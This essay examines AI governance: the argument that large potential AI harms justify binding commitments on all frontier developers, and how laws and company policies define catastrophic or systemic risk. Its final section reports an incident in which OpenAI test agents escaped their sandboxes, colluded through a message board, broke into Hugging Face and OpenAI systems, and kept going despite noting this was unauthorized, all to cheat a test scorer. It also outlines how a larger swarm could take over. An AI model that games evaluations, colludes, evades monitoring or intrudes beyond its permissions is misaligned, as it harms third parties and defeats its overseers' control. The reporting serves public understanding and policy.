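# The size of potential AI risks as a justification for industry-wide governance commitments

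## The argument from the size of the risk

AI governance covers the laws, promises and institutions people use to try to steer how companies build and release artificial intelligence. One of the most common arguments in the field is that advanced AI could do so much harm that every company at the leading edge should take on safety duties before the harm occurs, and none should be free to stay out. Few companies are at the leading edge, and the best known include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They build general-purpose models, which can write software, answer questions in biology or carry out long tasks on a computer with little human help.

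Scientists, politicians and the heads of the companies themselves have used the argument since at least 2023, though usually only part of it. Written out in full, it needs five premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause harm of very great magnitude.
2. The probability of such harm is too high to ignore.
3. For harm of that size, even a low probability warrants costly precautions.
4. The precautions must come before the harm, and they must come from developers.
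5. One developer's precautions are not enough, so the duties must bind all of them.

This list is a reconstruction, since few sources state every step, and many people who warn about AI have never said whether they accept the last one. Separating the steps helps because each needs a different kind of support. Biologists and security researchers can gather evidence on whether AI could help someone start a pandemic. No experiment can settle whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of that pandemic would justify holding back a useful product, because the answer depends partly on how people weigh lives against benefits. Whether a careful company protects anyone while its rivals carry on as before depends on how competition works and how the harm would spread.

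A person can also agree with much of the list and still reject the conclusion. Someone who expects courts to make companies pay for any damage afterwards has little reason to demand duties in advance. Someone else may want every developer to take strict precautions but trust each one to write its own. The conclusion also leaves open whether the companies would be bound by a promise they sign together or by a statute.

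### Risk, magnitude and three kinds of rule

An apartment building can illustrate the argument. Most tenants cook on ordinary stoves, but a few run commercial kitchens with gas burners more powerful than any the building has had before, and they install stronger ones every few months.

A risk combines the magnitude of a harm with its likelihood. Magnitude includes severity, breadth and reversibility. In a fire, for example, severity is how bad the harm is for the people affected, usually counted in deaths, injuries or money. Breadth is how far the fire reaches, whether one kitchen, one floor or the whole street. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the damage, which is possible for a scorched wall but not for a death. Likelihood is separate from magnitude because a huge harm can be very improbable and a trivial one nearly certain.

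To compare harms that differ so much, risk analysts often calculate an expected harm by multiplying the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose that each year a building has a one-in-ten chance of a pan fire that does $500 of damage, and a one-in-10,000 chance of a fire that destroys the building, at a cost of $20 million. The pan fire adds $50 a year to the expected harm and the larger fire adds $2,000. Almost all of the total comes from an event that most tenants will never see, and this is the intuition behind spending heavily on improbable disasters.

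The same calculation shows two weaknesses in the intuition. First, nobody has long records for kitchens like these, so it is hard to refute a tenant who puts the chance of the great fire at one in a million. At that probability, the great fire adds only $20 a year to the expected loss, less than the pan fires do. Second, the calculation treats one destroyed building as equal to 40,000 burned pans, and many people would reject that equivalence if anyone were asleep upstairs.

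The commercial kitchens stand for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The group changes as the technology advances, because a model that is among the most capable this year will be ordinary next year.

AI developers can be governed by company policies, joint voluntary pledges or laws. A developer writes its own company policy and can rewrite it. In a joint voluntary pledge, several companies agree to the same commitments. AI companies have signed several of these, including the commitments that 16 technology companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and the one-page White House Accord of September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that President Trump described the accord as "morally binding". A law can be enforced with inspections and fines, and it applies even to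 developers that refused to sign a pledge. Either a pledge or a law can be an industry-wide commitment, provided it is meant to bind every frontier developer.

People disagree about how much weaker a pledge is than a law. The Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, a newsletter article about the Seoul commitments, argued that companies can break such promises without serious repercussions, and that profit will tempt them to. A reader with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries replied in a comment that this was too simple. The reader argued that a company that abandons a public promise looks untrustworthy to its staff and to regulators, and may face claims for deceptive advertising or for misleading its shareholders. The reader added that large organisations find it hard to dismantle teams and procedures once they exist, but still agreed that binding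 legislation would be much stronger.

The building example also shows why anyone would want one rule for every kitchen. Fire spreads, so a careful tenant can lose everything to a careless neighbour. Care also costs money. If a careful owner serves dinner an hour late, customers go next door, and the owner comes under pressure to cut corners. Spreading harm and competitive pressure are separate reasons for binding everyone, and the public documents on AI differ in which one they rely on.

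### The extinction statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on May 30, 2023. The statement says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not, as the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out.

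The sentence describes a harm of the greatest possible magnitude, since extinction would reach everyone and nobody could reverse it. It is much less informative about probability. The word "risk" implies some chance, but the signatories gave no figure. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war suggests that AI deserves serious money and attention, as those dangers do even in years when neither occurs, but it doesn't indicate how much would be worth giving up to reduce the risk. The sentence also doesn't mention developers or any duty, so a signatory could consistently want a large research programme and no new rule for any company.

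The center deliberately kept the statement brief. In a preamble, it explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might open up discussion and make it common knowledge how many experts were worried. The brevity let people with very different politics sign, but it also means that the signatures are evidence of shared worry and not of agreement on what to do about it.

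Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, went further in the press release, arguing that pandemics had not been on the public's mind before COVID-19 and that it was not too early to put guardrails in place for AI. Hendrycks said that both industry and governments had to confront the danger, and that reducing it would take global action. This is a case for acting before harm occurs, and it begins to identify who should act, but it does not establish a duty for every developer.

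### The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023

Five months later, at an AI safety summit in Britain, representatives of the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The declaration describes "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. It defines these as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, along with some specialised systems that could do harm. The participants were most concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

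The declaration affirms that the harm could be very great, but in milder terms than the extinction statement and without defining "catastrophic". It does not estimate how likely the harm is. The governments wrote that the capabilities of these models are hard to predict because nobody fully understands them, and took this as a reason to study the risks urgently. If anything, they leaned against costly precautions, recognising the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation that maximises the benefits of AI while taking the risks into account.

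The declaration adds most on the role of developers. The governments affirmed that those who build unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, through safety testing, evaluations and other measures. This is close to the fourth premise, and the extinction statement has nothing like it. But the passage only states a responsibility. On dangerous capabilities, the governments "encourage" developers to be transparent.

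To justify binding everyone, the governments argued that many AI risks cross borders, so countries should cooperate. But each country would make its own policies, which could differ with national circumstances. One country could therefore regulate its developers strictly while another left them alone. The text may be cautious because a document that the United States, China and the European Union can all accept will tend to contain only what the most reluctant of them would agree to.

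### The employee statement of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had more than 1,200 signatures in early press reports and later reached 1,386. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI helped with the wording, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies' systems.

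The signatories were worried about the automation of AI research. If AI systems take over designing their successors, each generation might build the next faster than people could. The employees saw "a real risk" that capabilities would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing progress across the whole frontier.

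The shared text describes no catastrophe, although many people read it as a warning of one. Losing control of a system can lead to harm, but the signatories did not say how many people it might hurt or how badly. They called the risk real without putting a number on it. Some were blunter in the comments beside their names, which express only their personal views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a race towards an "intelligence explosion", the point at which AI's ability to create better AI becomes self-sustaining, and compared that explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Gao added that survival required coordination to slow the race. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote of "catastrophic harms".

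The employees also asked for less than a slowdown. Nolan (2026) reported this in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, citing Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network. Wildeford said the signatories he had talked to wanted the ability to slow down later, with support from a third party, rather than a pause. Preparing to slow down requires far less sacrifice than slowing down, so someone who thinks the danger is fairly modest can support the preparation without accepting that a low probability already justifies large sacrifices.

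The statement is fairly clear that the tools should exist before anyone needs them. It is vaguer about developers' duties, since its request was addressed to the US government and the signatories promised nothing on their employers' behalf. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, asked in a personal comment that companies start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government steps in.

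Of the three documents, this one comes closest to the fifth premise. The employees wrote that every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. Their reason for acting together is competition, while the reason given at Bletchley was that harm can spread. Experts likewise told Nolan that a company that slowed alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies want a neutral body that can check compliance and hold all of them to the same rules at the same time. Even so, the signatories asked for the means to coordinate without specifying whether a treaty, a law or a pledge should make the commitments binding.

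Others soon drew stronger conclusions. A week after the statement was published, US congressman Josh Gottheimer cited it and the recent escapes by AI models in a call for "clear, mandatory rules" (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). In September, the lawmakers behind several state AI laws called such incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Amodei came closer to the full argument that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave a rough figure for the possible damage and proposed duties for every frontier company. None of the three collective documents gives a probability of harm or states what sacrifices would be justified to reduce the risk, so anyone who uses them to argue for binding rules has to find those premises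 elsewhere.

### Lines of disagreement

TechTarget noted in its report on the 2023 statement that some critics reject the emphasis on extinction and would first address harms that AI already causes, such as bias. Others doubt that the largest harms are likely, or that anyone can estimate their probability well enough to base policy on it. People who accept a small probability still disagree about whether it can outweigh the benefits that precautions would delay and the money at stake. According to Axios, roughly 40 percent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI.

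People disagree about whether to impose duties in advance or wait for clearer evidence of harm before writing rules. They also disagree about who should write the rules. Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry should not shape its own regulation, and that outside monitoring fails unless a government enforces it. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, questioned the companies' motives. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, or else reveal a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. Opponents of a slowdown also object that limits on American companies would let Chinese developers catch up. If that happened, a commitment covering every frontier developer in the United States would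 still not cover the whole industry.

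## Which harms count as catastrophic or systemic

The argument's first premise is that advanced AI could cause very great harm, and judging that premise requires knowing how great the harm has to be. In 2023, the governments at Bletchley warned of "catastrophic" harm without defining the word. Since then, California and New York have written numerical thresholds into law, several AI companies have chosen their own definitions, and the European Union has based its rules on a broader idea, systemic risk. The smallest harm that meets one definition of catastrophic can be thousands of times smaller than the harms another describes. The definitions also differ on whether the harm has to happen all at once.

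### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. Its definition of "catastrophic risk", which appears in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, has four conditions, and a risk must meet all of them:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material, and it comes from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
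2. That activity would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.
3. The harm would arise from a single incident.
4. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

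The fourth condition may exclude more harms than the numerical thresholds do. Suppose a criminal steers a model step by step through a cyberattack that destroys $5 billion of property. The damage is five times the threshold, but the attack seems to fall outside the definition because a human supervised the model throughout. The legislature also excluded risks from information that anyone can find elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful federal government activity. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the bill, explains that a fall in share prices doesn't count as damage to property either.

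The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined "critical harm" as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). That version never took effect. In March 2026, Hochul signed an amendment, New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which replaced the definition with California's, including the single-incident requirement and the list of model behaviors that qualify. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

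California also lowered its threshold for the number of victims. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a draft of SB 53 that set it at more than 100 people. Both states halved the number of victims but left the sum of money unchanged, so the exact number of people doesn't mean much. The threshold of 50 is a judgement about when a state should pay attention, and lawmakers could reasonably have chosen 30 or 200.

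### Company policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding which dangerous abilities to watch for, sets a far higher threshold than California's SB 53. It reserves the term "severe harm" for outcomes that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that do economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds" at least 200, those figures are at least 40 times SB 53's number of people and 200 times its dollar amount. Economic damage is also a broader measure, since it can include business lost while a payment system is down, whereas SB 53 counts only damage to property or loss of it. OpenAI said it chose a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their magnitude, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

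OpenAI gives a second definition of "severe harm" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California and European Union law and published in May 2026. The risks of severe harm in that document include those of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. OpenAI therefore uses the same term for harms that differ in size by a factor of 40 or more. The newer framework notes that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently, and when OpenAI (2026) announced the newer framework, it called the older one the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

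The higher figure may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the *Preparedness Framework* was under revision. OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, does not define "catastrophic risk" with a number. In a footnote, the company explains that it uses the term in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It handles the thresholds in laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. The closest the policy comes to a measurement is another footnote, where Anthropic says it is concerned about new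 kinds of chemical and biological weapons whose consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and even two million deaths would be 40,000 times California's figure.

Google DeepMind and Meta are harder to classify. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes both companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), which compares 12 such documents. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds where a model's capabilities could pose a heightened risk of "severe harm". Meta bases its thresholds on how far a model would uniquely enable scenarios that might produce "a catastrophic outcome". Neither quoted definition includes a number of deaths or dollars.

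| Law or policy | Term | Unit | Number | Must one incident cause the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | People killed or seriously injured, or property damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Catastrophic risk | Same as California | Same as California | Yes |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Severe harm | People killed or gravely injured, or economic damage | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
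| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Systemic risk | Fatalities or property damage, among other severe harms | More than 50 people, or $1 billion | Yes, for these figures |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Catastrophic risk | Threats to existence or to global systems | None | No |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, quoted by METR | Severe harm | Not specified | None | Not specified |
| Meta, quoted by METR | Catastrophic outcome | Not specified | None | Not specified |

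These policies often use vague words. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, partly because many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. By that standard, OpenAI's definition is unusually informative, though its figures are rough. A company that promises to prevent "severe harm" without saying how large a harm counts can always argue later that a particular harm wasn't severe. But the scores measure what the companies wrote down, and a company with a vague policy may still be careful in practice.

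### Systemic risk in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act sets no minimum number of deaths for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer through the businesses that build on its model to the people who use their products.

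Before anyone applies that definition to a particular risk, officials have to establish which models are capable enough to need checking. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains that a model qualifies if technical evaluations show high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities once a developer has used more than 10^25 computing operations to train the model, a tenth of the amount at which California's law begins to apply. The Commission can also consider other criteria listed in an annex, including the model's size, the quality of its training data, its autonomy and its impact on the market. The paper found it unclear what combination of these criteria would usually lead the Commission to designate a model.

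Reach also matters at this stage, because the annex presumes a high impact on the market once a developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This threshold counts customers rather than victims, but wide use can turn small faults into large ones. If 10,000 firms build their customer service on one model, they all inherit any flaw in it, and the flaw may appear at all of them in the same week, even though no single firm would notice anything close to a catastrophe.

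The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers more detailed guidance. Developers can sign it as a way to show that they comply with the Act. The code treats three characteristics as essential to a systemic risk, and they restate the Act's definition: a link to high-impact capabilities, a significant impact on the EU market, and the ability to spread along the value chain. It then lists six characteristics that contribute to making a risk systemic:

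- The risk grows with the model's capabilities.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise quickly, perhaps before anyone can respond.
- It can compound or cascade, setting off other risks or making them worse.
- Its effects are difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can trigger harm out of all proportion to their number.

Several of these items correspond to the parts of magnitude. Reach and cascades make a harm broader, and the fifth item is reversibility, which California's definition does not mention. Speed does not make a harm bigger if the victims are the same, but it is on the list because a fast harm leaves less time to limit the damage.

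The code also requires signatories to always assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same four categories. Manipulation, such as a campaign to sway an election, is not among the model behaviors that California's definition covers, and it might injure nobody.

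This breadth makes it uncertain which harms count. Two competent assessors could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether its effect on the market was "significant". The code also doesn't settle how to measure the risk. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and experts have not agreed on what the state of the art is.

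### Hard cases

If a terrorist used a model's expert help to release a chemical agent that killed 49 people, the deaths alone would fall two short of the threshold in the California and New York laws. The laws count serious injuries as well as deaths, so two badly injured survivors would be enough to cross it, and such an attack would almost certainly injure many more. The definition also covers the risk before any attack. A model that can help someone kill 49 people can probably help someone kill 60, so its developer would have a catastrophic risk to manage whatever the final count.

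The number of victims matters more after the attack. Both states require developers to report a "critical safety incident". For some incidents a single injury is enough, for example when a developer loses control of its model or when someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If an ordinary customer misused the model, neither of these would apply, and the duty to report would depend on whether a catastrophic risk had "materialized". With only 49 victims, lawyers could dispute whether it had. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the difference between 49 and 51 is irrelevant because both are far below its threshold of thousands.

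Many small harms from one product are a more serious difficulty. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot, and in one year its bad medical advice leads to the death of one user in 200,000. That makes 5,000 deaths, about a hundred times the figure in SB 53, but each is a separate incident with one victim. For a harm to count, the law also requires the model to have done one of the things on a list, and giving bad medical advice isn't on it. The deaths reach the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition, which doesn't require a single incident. But the three areas OpenAI tracks under that policy are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, so some other part of its safety work would have to address the deaths.

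The EU's definition fits this case best, since it covers both reach and public health. A developer could still argue that the harm falls outside the definition, because a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and a much weaker chatbot might have given the same bad advice.

#### Harm without an incident

Some researchers worry about harms that build up too slowly for anyone to say when they happened. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risks, in which an advanced system causes an abrupt catastrophe, with accumulative ones. Accumulative risks arise when lesser harms such as manipulation, insecure systems, surveillance and economic disruption interact over years and weaken a society's ability to recover. A shock that the society would once have survived may then cause it to collapse. A single-incident test could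 in principle cover that last shock, but it would leave out the years of damage that made the collapse possible.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describe a harm that may develop without a shock. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, audiences and soldiers. If AI takes over more of those roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, and the remaining means of control, such as voting and consumer choice, could weaken too. These changes could reinforce one another until people could no longer reverse them. This could happen without injuries or property damage. If the economy were growing quickly, the outcome would also fall outside OpenAI's definition, which counts deaths, injuries and economic damage. Anthropic's phrase about destabilising global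 systems could cover it, as could the EU's reference to society as a whole.

Both works are conceptual arguments, and neither shows that such a decline is likely. A sceptic can reply that slow change gives people time to notice and correct it, as democracies have sometimes done with pollution or monopolies. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the process weakens the institutions that would do the correcting. Even a lawmaker who was persuaded would have trouble writing this harm into a legal definition, because no single company's model would be responsible for the decline and a court would have no particular act to examine. The case for binding all developers might be especially strong for gradual disempowerment, since one developer could do very little to prevent it alone, but the definitions in California and New York do not cover it at all.

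#### Near misses

A near miss does little harm, but it can show that a larger harm may be more likely than people had thought. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control, copies itself to outside computers and is shut down an hour later with nobody hurt. The harm is tiny under every definition, as it should be, because magnitude measures what happened. A definition of harm can sensibly leave out the near miss, provided that another rule ensures it is reported.

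The two state laws cover loss of control only in part. It counts as a critical safety incident when it causes death or bodily injury. If nobody is hurt, it still counts if the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk and must occur outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during internal cybersecurity evaluations, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, so it is debatable whether the rule would cover that incident.

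California's legislators limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm, a change the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists among those made to address opponents' concerns. This made the law less burdensome, but it also gave up some information about near misses. Stelling and colleagues point out that older high-risk industries became safer by learning from one accident after another, which may not be possible with AI if some of its accidents are irreversible or global. If they are right, near misses are especially valuable because the industry can learn from them without suffering an accident.

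One threshold in Anthropic's policy covers AI systems whose sabotage could irreversibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. A model that secretly tampered with its successor's training would meet that description even if it did no visible damage for years.

### The objection from present harms

Critics of the single-incident approach argue that it draws attention away from the harms AI is already doing. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk "rather than more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns", according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A biased system that wrongly turned down a million loan applicants would hurt far more people than an attack that injured 51. There is also more evidence for these harms because they have already happened.

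The objection is also moral. It is hard to see why 60 deaths in one explosion should matter more than 6,000 deaths in 6,000 homes. A single-incident rule leaves out burned pans, however many there are, whereas the calculation of expected harm for the apartment building included every one.

Defenders of a narrow definition reply that it keeps the duties few enough to enforce. They argue that a regulator who must police every harm a general-purpose model can cause will probably police none of them well, and that a law covering all those harms invites broad opposition. California's experience gives this argument some support. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and signed SB 53 the next year after legislators cut it back to what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called a "very light-touch approach" focused on transparency. The two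 bills differed in many other ways, so the narrower definition doesn't fully explain the different outcomes. Anthropic gives a similar reason for limiting its policy to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and deals with other harms through its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society.

A law on catastrophic risk need not be the only law that covers AI. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act has a separate category of "high-risk" systems, defined by what people use them for. Software that evaluates job candidates belongs there, and the general-purpose model underneath it may also come under the rules on systemic risk. With such a division, the law can address bias in hiring even if its definition of catastrophe is too narrow to include it. Critics of a narrow definition have a much better case where no other law covers the harm.

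The reply also defends a high threshold better than it defends the single-incident rule. Legislators could keep the duties few and still count, say, more than 1,000 deaths linked to one model in a year, but the model's role in those deaths would be harder to prove. Investigators can reconstruct one explosion and examine what the model contributed to it. To show that a chatbot caused 1,000 scattered deaths, they would need to compare its users statistically with similar people who did not use it, and only the company may have the data. Drug regulators already do this kind of work, which is slow and expensive, when they look for rare side effects. The single-incident rule therefore looks more like a practical choice about what to regulate first than a principled account of which harms are large.

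### Thresholds that differ by orders of magnitude

Because of these differences, people who argue about "catastrophic risk" without giving a size may be talking about different harms. A legislator may have 51 serious injuries in mind, an OpenAI employee thousands of deaths, and someone at Anthropic a threat to civilisation. All three could agree that the risk is real and still disagree about what it justifies.

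This confusion is especially damaging to the argument from magnitude, which needs a harm that is both very large and reasonably likely. When the same word covers a very large harm and a likely one, readers can mistake them for a single harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year AI has a one in ten chance of contributing to an incident with 51 deaths and a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to a pandemic with a million deaths. The incident adds about five expected deaths a year, and the pandemic adds 100. If a campaigner says that the chance of a catastrophe is one in ten and that a catastrophe could kill a million people, each statement is true under some definition of "catastrophe". But a reader who combines them would get 100,000 expected deaths a year, a thousand times the correct figure for the pandemic.

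Opponents of regulation can make the same mistake in reverse when they show that human extinction is very unlikely and conclude that catastrophic risk is a fantasy. California's definition also covers the risk of a cyberattack in which a model, acting without meaningful human oversight, destroys $2 billion of property, and people can take that risk seriously without believing in extinction. A company can also report truthfully that its model poses little catastrophic risk as its own policy defines the term, even though the model poses a risk that California law calls catastrophic.

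Risk estimates that use the word "catastrophe" should also state the size of the harm. Without it, people can't dispute "a one in ten chance of catastrophe" with evidence or decide how much they would pay to prevent it. "A one in ten chance of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people" is a clumsy phrase, but it gives them the information they need to do both.

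## What incidents, tests and trials show about severity

Evidence about the severity of AI's harms comes from damage that has already happened, tests of what models can do, and reasoning about what a small event might have become with a more powerful model. Recorded damage is the hardest to dispute, but it sets only a minimum, because worse harm could still happen. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, such as find a flaw in widely used software, but not that anyone will use the ability or that defences will fail if someone does.

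AI has caused no harm on the scale of COVID-19, so any warning of such a harm is an extrapolation and is only as good as the assumptions behind it. In 2026, a cybersecurity test at OpenAI provided a real event to extrapolate from.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and did not intend the agents to communicate with each other or reach the open internet. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each of which requires an agent to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. Some of the tasks are impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898.

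OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that when the agents got stuck, they left messages for one another in a shared service that supplied software packages, and found a way through it to the internet. From July 10, they used login credentials that people had left exposed online and previously unknown software flaws to run code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained a limited amount of private data there. Agents also broke into OpenAI's research network, and by July 19, when a security alert prompted an investigation, they had administrator control of a cluster of machines.

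Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and one agent became a coordinator that sent hundreds of assignments to others.

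Both accounts trace the attack to cheating. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task. But they had read about the test online and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the data, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' attempts to look up solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the data was obtained, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

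The damage was slight. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The damage described in these accounts is far below the thresholds in California's law of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

The incident is much stronger evidence about capability and behavior. No person told the agents to attack another company. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized and carried on anyway. Others refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, but more than half of the agents that used the message board joined in.

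The test made an attack more likely than it would be in ordinary use, because OpenAI had left out the safeguards it gives its public products. When it reran the test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made both checks afterwards, when it knew what to look for. An internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet as early as late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant.

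The outside investigation had limits too. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The break-in at OpenAI's own network was outside their scope, so the report relies on the company's account of it. But the general pattern does not depend on this one case. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reported, and Anthropic had disclosed agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks.

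### From a small swarm to a large one

Amodei concedes that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but argues that a swarm with "a similar level of misalignment" and greater capabilities could have been catastrophic. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and potentially do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Damage on that scale would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm and be at least 20 times that of NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that the White House estimated did about $10 billion of damage.

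Six things must hold for a swarm to do that much damage:

1. Models become able to break into a vast number of differently built systems, and to keep control while defenders try to evict them.
2. Developers fail to train out the tendencies to cheat and to collude.
3. A swarm gets past its developer's isolation and monitoring.
4. The agents have some reason to spread far beyond their task.
5. The swarm, or the software it leaves behind, survives once people respond.
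6. The hijacked computers cause losses of that size.

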